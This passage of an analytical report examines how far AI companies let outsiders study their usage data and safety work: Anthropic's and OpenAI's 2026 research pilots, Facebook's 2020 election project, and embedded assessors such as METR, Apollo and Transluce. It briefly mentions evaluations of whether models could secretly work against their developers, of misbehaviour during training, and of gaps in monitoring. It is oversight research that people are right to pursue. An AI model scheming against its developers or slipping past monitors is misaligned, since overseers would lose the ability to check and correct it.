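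But an open model doesn't come with records of its users. If people run it on their own computers, nobody has those records, including the developer. Companies that pass requests to many models can provide some of this information. One of them, OpenRouter, published a study of about 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in December 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The study covered several developers' models, and no AI company can study its rivals' models this way. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users either.

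Official statistics are the best alternative source of data on jobs, because statistical agencies can sample the whole population. Their main weakness is sample size. The Current Population Survey, the government survey that Eckhardt and Goldschlag used, is too small to break down narrow age groups by their exposure to AI. If a monthly survey reached 600 workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs and 5% were unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the survey could easily miss a rise to 6%.

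Payroll and spending records are much larger, and they belong to companies that don't build AI models. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reports that, within the same firms, entry-level hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less for workers in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and they thought rising interest rates explained it better. According to Inc. Russia, a study by an economist at Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, found that firms using AI heavily increased their staff by about 10% in the two years after adopting it. Firms that are already growing may buy more AI, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

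The disagreement among these studies counts against the monopoly objection, because it shows that outsiders can argue about AI and employment with evidence that no AI company supplied. The companies' usage data would probably not settle the argument. Governments are also adding to this evidence. The Bank of England asks businesses about AI in its monthly survey, and the British government has set up an institute for AI economics.

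### Would the data stay closed without an institute?

If the companies closed their research teams and published nothing, the public would know less about how people use AI. Keynes reports that AI companies seem more willing to share data than earlier technology companies were, though not enough to lose their advantage. Kinder expects the economists who joined Google and Anthropic to push for more sharing. Critics might also discourage research if they punish companies for doing it. The public learned about Instagram's effects on teenagers because Meta had studied them and its research leaked.

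This is a good reason to want companies to do research. It is a weaker defence of any particular institute, because Anthropic published the first Economic Index a year before it founded one. The argument also compares the present arrangement only with one in which companies publish nothing. A company could instead give outsiders the data, or a law could require it to. Strauss and colleagues propose a system with three levels, in which approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. They want legal protection for participating companies, since detailed records could help people sue them.

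### A head start or a monopoly

A company loses its monopoly on knowledge of what a model can do once it releases the model, but it keeps its monopoly on knowledge of how people use it. Suppose a company claims in March that its unreleased model can find security holes better than most experts. If it starts selling the model in July, outsiders can test the claim then, so an exaggeration lasts four months. Suppose the company also claims in March that only 1% of its users follow medical advice from its models without seeing a doctor. Nobody outside can check that figure in July, or even ten years later.

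A company's head start can still matter a great deal if each new model renews it. In July the company will have another unreleased model, and a legislator deciding what to do about it will again have to rely on the company. By then, however, outsiders will have tested the earlier claim, and after several rounds they will know whether the company tends to exaggerate, though they cannot build up such a record for its figures on users.

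Models that a company never sells fall somewhere between the two. Outsiders can't test them directly, but they learn roughly what such models could do once a rival releases something as good. Outsiders can also partly check a company's estimate of its own research speed, since later products give some idea of how fast it was going.

Waiting can even make the problem with usage data worse. Companies delete many conversations after a set period to protect users' privacy, so when a researcher gets access in 2030, it may be impossible to find out how people used chatbots in 2026. Grouped totals would survive, but only for the questions the companies thought to ask at the time.

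## Outside researchers working on company data

Anyone can study conversations that people have agreed to make public. The best-known collection, WildChat, holds about a million conversations from people who received free use of ChatGPT in return for letting their chats be recorded and published. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large and comes from a website where visitors could try 25 models. Researchers can read every conversation in these collections, and critics can check the researchers' conclusions against the same data. But people who use a free research demonstration are not typical customers. Anthropic found that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and someone checking a confidential contract would presumably use another service.

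In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let selected outsiders study some of the company's usage data, and both companies described the research as independent. Facebook had worked with academics under a similar arrangement during the 2020 US presidential election, and the project's official observer concluded that it was not a model for others.

### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team began the pilot in February 2026 with three partners: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. All three used Anthropic Insights, the tool behind the Economic Index. A researcher writes a question, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups free-form answers under short descriptions.

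Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Anthropic wrote a guide to what the tool could do and drew up a collaboration agreement with each partner.
2. Each partner submitted a proposal and a set of questions. Anthropic's staff helped to put the questions into a form the tool could handle, and assessed the legal risk.
3. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, where the partners could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. The partners then had one last chance to revise.
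4. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
5. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations per partner, all from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code.
6. Anthropic's staff read the description of every group, altered or removed some, and sent the partners the rest.
7. The partners had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft, which Anthropic reviewed.

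No partner ever saw a conversation with a Claude user. The Stanford team, for example, received 891 groups, each with its size, a description and tables showing how the answers to one question related to the answers to another. The team based its whole paper on these.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford group prepared its questions. For each one, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which agreed 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten, then tried the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations before the final run.

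Anthropic's own researchers test their questions on real Claude conversations and refine them over several weeks. The partners couldn't do this, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review every time it sent them results. Some of their questions worked on WildChat but gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Employees had an advantage over outsiders in this pilot because of the review procedure, which Anthropic could change.

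### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic's agreements with its research partners let it check and change material before publication on only four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, the company's confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. They also state that partners may publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic's privacy rules specify that an unflattering result is not a breach of privacy, so the company can't easily cite privacy to remove one.

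Accuracy is the broadest of the four subjects, because almost any disagreement about a finding can look like one about accuracy. Anthropic reports that it asked only for some corrections to descriptions of how Insights works. Its published account doesn't mention anyone outside the company who would settle a dispute.

The Anthropic Institute's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share. The table shows how much of the free-form material the team altered or removed.

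| Partner | Groups altered or removed | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Removing 4.28% of conversations can't overturn a broad finding, but it can greatly distort the measured share of a rare feature. If half of the remaining conversations have some feature, and all the removed ones did too, the true share would be about 52%. If only 1% of the remaining conversations have the feature, the true share under the same assumption would be about 5%, five times what the researcher sees.

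The reason for the cuts therefore matters more than their size. Anthropic says it shared most of the material about misuse and held back only descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards. It told the partners which groups it had changed and why. Shao and colleagues write instead that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, so a reader of their paper could conclude that the data contained no misuse at all. Anthropic's version is more detailed and probably right, but it makes the data look more complete than the paper does.

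Anthropic also removed all the results for one Oxford question, and the 3.33% excludes them. The company strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. This may well be true, since the same thing happened to other questions after the WildChat stage. But Anthropic did not say in the appendix what the question asked, so outsiders can't judge the decision. Anthropic has published the exact results that the partners received, so anyone can redo their analysis, but not see what the company removed.

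Anthropic excluded from the METR sample all conversations by customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and by companies that use Claude through its API. The sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The exclusion is understandable because businesses have contracts that protect their information, but it removed the users who matter most for questions about jobs. The Economic Index found that API customers, for example, mostly have Claude do tasks directly.

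Anthropic also chose the partners. It picked groups that had expertise it lacked, that it already knew, and that it trusted to cope with the problems of a first attempt. That is a sensible way to run a trial, but it means the pilot can't show how Anthropic would treat a researcher it had reason to fear.

To test privacy, Anthropic gave the results to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify a user. The lab failed to identify anyone, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source program because the description included some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group, which will protect people better but hide more of the rare uses a researcher might want to find.

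### What the partners found

Shao and colleagues published the first full paper in November 2026, nine months after the partnerships began. They had Claude rate the stakes of each conversation by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. About a third of the conversations had no task with clear stakes. Of the others, 44% were "consequential", such as a delicate email to a client, and 12% were "high stakes", such as a contract with legal liability. The high-stakes share was largest in legal and financial guidance, at about 24%.

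Anthropic overstated this result when it wrote that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. The paper's figure is 56% of the conversations that had a task to rate, which is about 37% of all conversations. The researchers made a similar mistake in their abstract, where they report that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations. That figure leaves out the 30% of conversations in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. Claude actively taught the user in 47% of the whole sample.

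In 72% of conversations the person led and Claude assisted, while in 18% Claude did the work with little or no human input. The second kind was most common for routine documents and reached 59% for slide presentations. Shao and colleagues conclude that workers mostly engage actively with AI rather than passively deferring to it. The data support this conclusion for people who type into a chatbot, but not for business software or coding agents, which the sample left out. The researchers also warn that their findings may not apply to agents.

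They also found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user down, in half of all conversations. Users usually tried to fix the problem themselves, and challenging Claude's reasoning led to a productive outcome in 82% of cases. Anthropic's summary stressed that friction is often productive because it pushes people to clarify what they want, but it left out the causes. Claude's failings, such as missing abilities and invented facts, accounted for 39% of the friction, and a combination of unclear requests and Claude's misreadings accounted for another 42%. These figures are in the paper, but someone who read only the company's summary would get a more favorable picture.

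The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Its early results suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The patterns among states such as absorption and frustration resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing. The results don't yet show whether Claude's warmth improves users' moods or whether cheerful users get warmer replies.

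METR set out to measure how much time coding agents save. Anthropic chose a sample period that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare use before and after. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared the estimates with the actual times. Its early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's page still described the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished, so two of the three groups had published only a few sentences, on a page written by Anthropic.

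None of these findings is seriously embarrassing for Anthropic, so they don't test its promise to let partners publish embarrassing ones.

### Labels that nobody could check

Every result in the pilot depends on Claude's answers about conversations that no researcher could read. Anthropic also bars its own staff from reading conversations when they use Insights for research, so neither they nor the partners could check a few conversations to see whether Claude had misunderstood a question.

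The Stanford group's preparation reduces this worry only a little. A perfect score on ten conversations is weak evidence, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions to fit those same ten. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right 74% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts. The researchers used the 10,000 WildChat conversations to measure how evenly the labels were spread, on a scale from 0 (every conversation gets the same label) to 1 (all labels are equally common). The rating of stakes scored 0.75, so the question separated conversations into different categories. The score does not show that the labels were correct, since a program that assigned labels at random would score close to 1.

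A modest error rate can badly distort a small category. Suppose that 5% of conversations are truly high-stakes. Claude recognises 90% of them, but also gives the label to 8% of the others. The reported share would be:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.121

That is 12%, the same as the published figure for conversations with a task, even though Claude has labelled about 92% of the conversations correctly. There is no evidence that this happened, and one result in the paper is somewhat reassuring. A separate yes-or-no question about high-stakes tasks flagged 7.8% of all conversations, almost exactly the share implied by the main rating. But the same kind of model answered both questions from nearly identical definitions, so it could have made the same mistake twice.

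Researchers sometimes need to read the conversations to interpret a finding. On high-stakes tasks, users were less likely to rework what Claude wrote than on consequential ones (52% compared with 60%) and more likely to ask for explanations. Shao and colleagues take this in one passage to mean that people examine the output most closely when most is at risk, but in another they worry that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Reading a few dozen real examples would probably show which interpretation is better.

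Anthropic acknowledged these limits in its advice to the partners. In 2024 it had checked Insights by hand and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group. But that check covered only topic labels, so Anthropic warned against citing it in support of labels for Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are central to the Oxford study. Claude also tends to find a fault when asked for one, and may, for example, describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice".

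Anthropic also advised the partners not to treat the sizes of groups formed from free-form answers as precise measurements, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Shao and colleagues nonetheless give percentages to one decimal place for the causes of friction and for users' responses, which both come from such answers. The estimate that half of conversations contain friction comes from a simpler yes-or-no question and is probably more reliable.

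METR checked part of its work against an outside standard by comparing Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of programmers. The two were correlated, which is useful but doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If a task takes an hour without AI and half an hour with it, the worker is twice as fast. If Claude always guessed double the true time without AI, its guesses would correlate perfectly with the real times, but METR would calculate that the worker was four times as fast. This error wouldn't distort a comparison between two Claude models, because it would affect both equally.

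METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts from seven of METR's own staff, so the researchers could look at the data. They worried that the software might confuse messages typed by people with messages written by a model, so they checked 100 messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious errors. This took very little work, but none of the three partners could do the same with messages from Claude's customers.

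In its in-house research on Claude Code, Anthropic partly checked Claude's labels by comparing them with automatic records of whether a session had added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code had added or deleted lines. The method protects privacy and could work for outside researchers too, but it can't check labels for a user's frustration or understanding, which leave no such record.

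Anthropic's research policy forbids reading conversations, but reading them is technically possible, since authorised Trust and Safety staff can review individual accounts that may have broken Anthropic's rules. Researchers could read the conversations of volunteers who consent and measure how often Claude mislabels them. Volunteers would differ from other users, so the error rate would be approximate, but it would still be far better evidence than ten conversations from WildChat.

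### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI (2026) announced its Economic Research Exchange on 8 June and gave applicants four weeks to send a proposal of at most three pages. Anthropic had approached groups it knew, while OpenAI held an open competition. People from universities, research organisations and companies can apply, as can independent researchers. OpenAI gives priority to applicants who have published on the subject or have unusual data of their own.

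Some of the ten subjects in OpenAI's request for proposals (2026), such as who is not benefiting from AI and whether AI makes firms dependent on a few platforms, could produce unwelcome answers. Each chosen project receives a single grant of $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, which comes to $70,000 over six months or $115,000 over a year. These sums are small compared with Anthropic's multimillion-dollar research grants but useful to an individual economist.

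OpenAI gives outside researchers "approved, privacy-safe" product and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. It rules out sharing conversations, so these researchers will have the same difficulty checking labels as Anthropic's partners. They may get more in other respects. The applicant or an assistant has to do the analysis personally, after a technical screening. Applicants also state on the form whether their project needs to link OpenAI's data with outside records. An economist who could connect ChatGPT use to employment or wages could study effects that Anthropic's grouped totals can't show. How many projects will get such links depends on agreements that OpenAI hasn't published.

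OpenAI selects the projects, partly by how well they fit its Economic Research team's priorities. Researchers must share their findings with the team during the project and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The company promises them independence in study design and analysis, but wants to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context" in what they publish.

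The last phrase is the most worrying part of the terms. Whether a paper on job losses has enough context is a matter of opinion, and a company that dislikes the paper can always ask for more. OpenAI may use the phrase only to prevent misunderstandings of its data, but its published terms don't expressly protect inconvenient findings, as Anthropic's agreements do. The terms are preliminary, so a signed contract could be better or worse.

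The first cohort doesn't seem to have been chosen for obedience. Edward Miguel of Berkeley founded a centre that promotes open methods in social science, including registering studies in advance. Anders Humlum of Chicago is known for a 2025 study with Emilie Vestergaard that found chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or working hours in Denmark. That result might reassure workers, but a company that promotes AI as economically transformative would hardly have wanted it. OpenAI expects short projects to take between two and six months, so researchers chosen at the end of July would have had little time to publish anything by the end of 2026.

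### Facebook and the 2020 election

Facebook, now Meta, announced its election project in August 2020. It approached two academics, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 others. The academics designed the studies with Facebook's researchers and registered their plans in advance. Facebook paid for the research but not for the academics' time. The lead academic authors had the final say over the papers, and the company could object only on legal or privacy grounds.

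Unlike the 2026 programmes, the project included experiments on users who had given their consent. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. For some of them, the researchers replaced the algorithm that ranks posts with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these people spent less time on the platforms than those who kept the usual algorithm, but their political attitudes were not measurably different. The researchers surveyed participants to measure their attitudes, whereas Anthropic's partners had to infer what people felt or learned from what they typed.

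The first four papers appeared in July 2023, three in Science and one in Nature. Science also published an article by Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the project's independent observer. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for later collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

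Wagner objected to the arrangement between Meta and the academics. Meta's staff handled the raw data and ran the analysis. They also knew what data existed, so the academics depended on them even to work out what they could ask. Wagner thought Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. He wanted academics to be able to study platforms without relying on the companies for funding, infrastructure, data and analysis.

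In the project's defence, its terms gave the academics control of the text and left Meta no right to block a result. Meta emphasised the papers' reassuring findings. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to research showing little evidence that the platforms' main features alone cause harmful polarisation. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of Meta's academic partners disagreed with the company's reading.

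In September 2024, Science published a more technical criticism by Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues of the experiment with the newest-first feed. During the election period, Meta had made emergency changes to its normal algorithm to limit misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues calculated that these changes had cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. Guess and colleagues stood by their results, and their original paper had warned that a different ranking system might have produced a different outcome. The experiment was sound, but it revealed less about Facebook in ordinary times than many readers assumed.

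In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Without that report, the error could have lasted much longer. Researchers who use Anthropic's or OpenAI's data usually have no second source to check it against.

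### Whether the newer programmes answer Wagner

The table compares the three arrangements as the companies and researchers have described them.

| | Facebook, 2020 | Anthropic's pilot, 2026 | OpenAI's Exchange, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of researchers | Facebook chose the two leaders, who chose the rest | Anthropic | OpenAI, after an open call |
| Choice of questions | Academics and company staff | The partners, within what the tool could do | The applicants, if the project fits OpenAI's priorities |
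| Analysis | Company staff | Claude labelled the conversations; the partners analysed the totals | The outside researchers |
| Money from the company | Research costs | Data runs and some computing credits | Research costs and a grant |
| Company's review before publication | Law and privacy | Privacy, misuse, confidential information, accuracy | Accuracy, privacy, law, "appropriate context" |
| Observer of the whole project | Yes | None announced | None announced |

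Both programmes partly address Wagner's complaint that the company's staff did the analysis. OpenAI's goes further, because its outside researchers will work with the data themselves. Anthropic's partners analysed their own results, but only after Claude had interpreted the conversations and Anthropic's staff had removed some of the groups.

Anthropic does better than OpenAI at letting outside researchers choose their questions. METR picked a subject that Anthropic's economists were also studying, which gave outsiders a chance to reach a different answer from similar data. OpenAI invites proposals on almost any economic subject but selects those that fit its priorities, so a researcher who expects close competition has a reason to propose a question the company wants answered.

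A Stanford research grant supported Shao and colleagues' work, although Anthropic paid to process the data. OpenAI pays the lead researchers themselves, which Facebook avoided doing. A $25,000 grant is unlikely to sway a tenured professor's opinion, but it gives critics an easy objection that OpenAI could have prevented by sending the money through an independent body.

Neither company has solved the problem that its employees know the data better than its partners do. Anthropic's guide to Insights and its frank list of the tool's weaknesses helped, but the partners still had to write their questions without having seen any real conversations with Claude.

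Under the 2026 programmes, outside researchers still need the companies' permission to work on their data. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and is still deciding whether it can expand it. OpenAI's terms create no obligation until both sides sign a contract. Either company could end its programme after a disappointing paper without breaking a promise, and only a legal right of access for researchers would change that.

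Anthropic allowed less independent oversight than Facebook had. Facebook let an outsider observe its project from the inside and publish a critical account in a leading journal. Anthropic let Imperial College test the privacy of its results, but nobody independent watched its staff decide what to remove. An observer could have read the Oxford question that Anthropic dropped, looked at the results, and reported whether they were misleading or merely unwelcome.

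## Assessors inside the company and legal duties to disclose

The academics in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes study the companies' customers. Since the autumn of 2026 both companies have also let in embedded assessors, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff, to study its safety work. A few laws in Europe and the United States require companies to give certain information to a regulator or to approved academics, who then don't have to rely on the in-house researchers for it.

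### From a pledge to a pilot

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay mainly argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators inside a company can watch a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees. This access, it said, lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Ordinary outside testers get a model to test and rarely see any of this.

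OpenAI published its principles for assessors on 22 September. They included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A week later both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to using independent auditors or evaluators.

A Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, and OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November.

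### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested OpenAI's models before. The other two are Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves in advance the staff it may interview |
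| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor and then decides what access the work requires. METR sets its own priorities within the one training run it assesses. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

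The assessors work on OpenAI's premises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power. It must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

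A disagreement goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee doesn't answer to OpenAI's managers, which is an advantage over Anthropic's pilot for academics, where Anthropic announced no outside referee for disagreements. But the Foundation is a large OpenAI shareholder, so the committee isn't disinterested.

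Access to staff is much tighter. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a serious worry would probably say nothing under those conditions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

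Apollo can use what approved employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that someone had turned off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but readers might not learn what information was missing.

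OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period usually stops people from joining a company soon after assessing it, or from assessing a former employer. The field is small enough to need both rules. Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had earlier worked with Stix and colleagues on Apollo's study of internal models.

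OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from publications, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo's terms rule out cuts made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee but can't tell the public anything it learns about unreleased models, which outsiders have no other way to test.

The other limit is delay. OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". The term comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw often give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Waiting makes sense if the news would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify if an assessor finds that the company broke one of its own rules, because that information would not help an attacker.

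### Employee-like or not

The strongest evidence that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise comes from Transluce, one of the chosen assessors. It says its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access, and calls the pilot a first step before a broader assessment in early 2027. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He has a grievance against the company, but he was its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such visits work.

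OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to interview employees who aren't on the approved list. Some of OpenAI's caution is reasonable, since METR also works inside Anthropic and a careless remark could reveal one company's secrets to the other.

The pilots are still far larger than what came before. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three outsiders had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, or 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four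 months at OpenAI, or about 500 working days if all six work full-time.

More time doesn't help assessors if the company withholds the relevant records. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not answer its main question. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". The article includes no reply from OpenAI, so the dispute may look different once Apollo publishes its reports.

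### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

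Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Employee-like access may not achieve this, because AI companies keep some projects from most of their employees. An assessor with the same access as the risk team will miss anything the risk team hasn't been told about.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has planned three levels of access:

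1. Evaluators do a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
3. They have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those at the second level.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the first level. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Accenture will test models and their safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

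METR's recent reviews suggest that the formal terms of a review do not reliably predict how much a company will cut. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes. For METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed two weeks later, Anthropic had no announced veto, only a right to redact non-public information, yet it cut most of the key evidence.

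The difference probably comes from what METR had seen. The earlier review was based only on the internal version of a Risk Report, while the second drew on weeks of access to measurements that competitors would like to have. A company has to cut more when the assessor has learned more, so a report without redactions may just mean that the assessor saw little. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

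### How publication review worked before

Until 2026 outside evaluators generally had weaker rights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. Assessors also had to keep confidential the outputs of unreleased models, their own results from testing those models, and the terms of the contract.

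Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether a criminal could retrain it to help with biological or computer attacks. It asked METR and others to review the method, and accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 suggestions, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight. The difference is probably due to one urgent request that OpenAI met only partly.

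METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities count as "High", a level of danger in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI answered that it weighs all the evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't reveal them.

OpenAI then reviewed METR's public account, which appeared in October 2025. METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. The reference was in the passage about the missing criteria, the issue on which METR was least satisfied. Readers can still see that METR was dissatisfied, but not how the paper changed while OpenAI was responding to the criticism. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote, which OpenAI presumably also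 approved.

This mild case shows that a review can leave every conclusion intact and still remove some of the evidence readers would need to judge those conclusions. One case can't show how often companies ask for more.

### Who pays, and what a refusal costs

OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom declined. It said that payment never depended on the results. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, only computing power and equipment. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and is funded by donations and public money, including from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

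Accenture is in a different position, because Anthropic pays it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a second reason not to alarm customers. Accounting firms had the same problem. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved Enron's false accounts.

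A company faces few consequences for refusing an assessor. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which assessors to admit, and an organisation they turn away has no right of appeal, though it can publicise the refusal and test released models as any customer can. Government bodies can also be refused. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute.

An assessor already inside has a little more power because its public complaints embarrass the company, and Apollo has complained publicly. But if Apollo left in protest, it would lose its access, and OpenAI could point to the three assessors who stayed. Non-profits that depend on a few companies for something to study therefore have a reason to accept poor terms and hope for better ones later.

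*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" among his proposals. These are proposals from one company's chief executive, so for now assessors enter only by invitation.

### A right to data in European law

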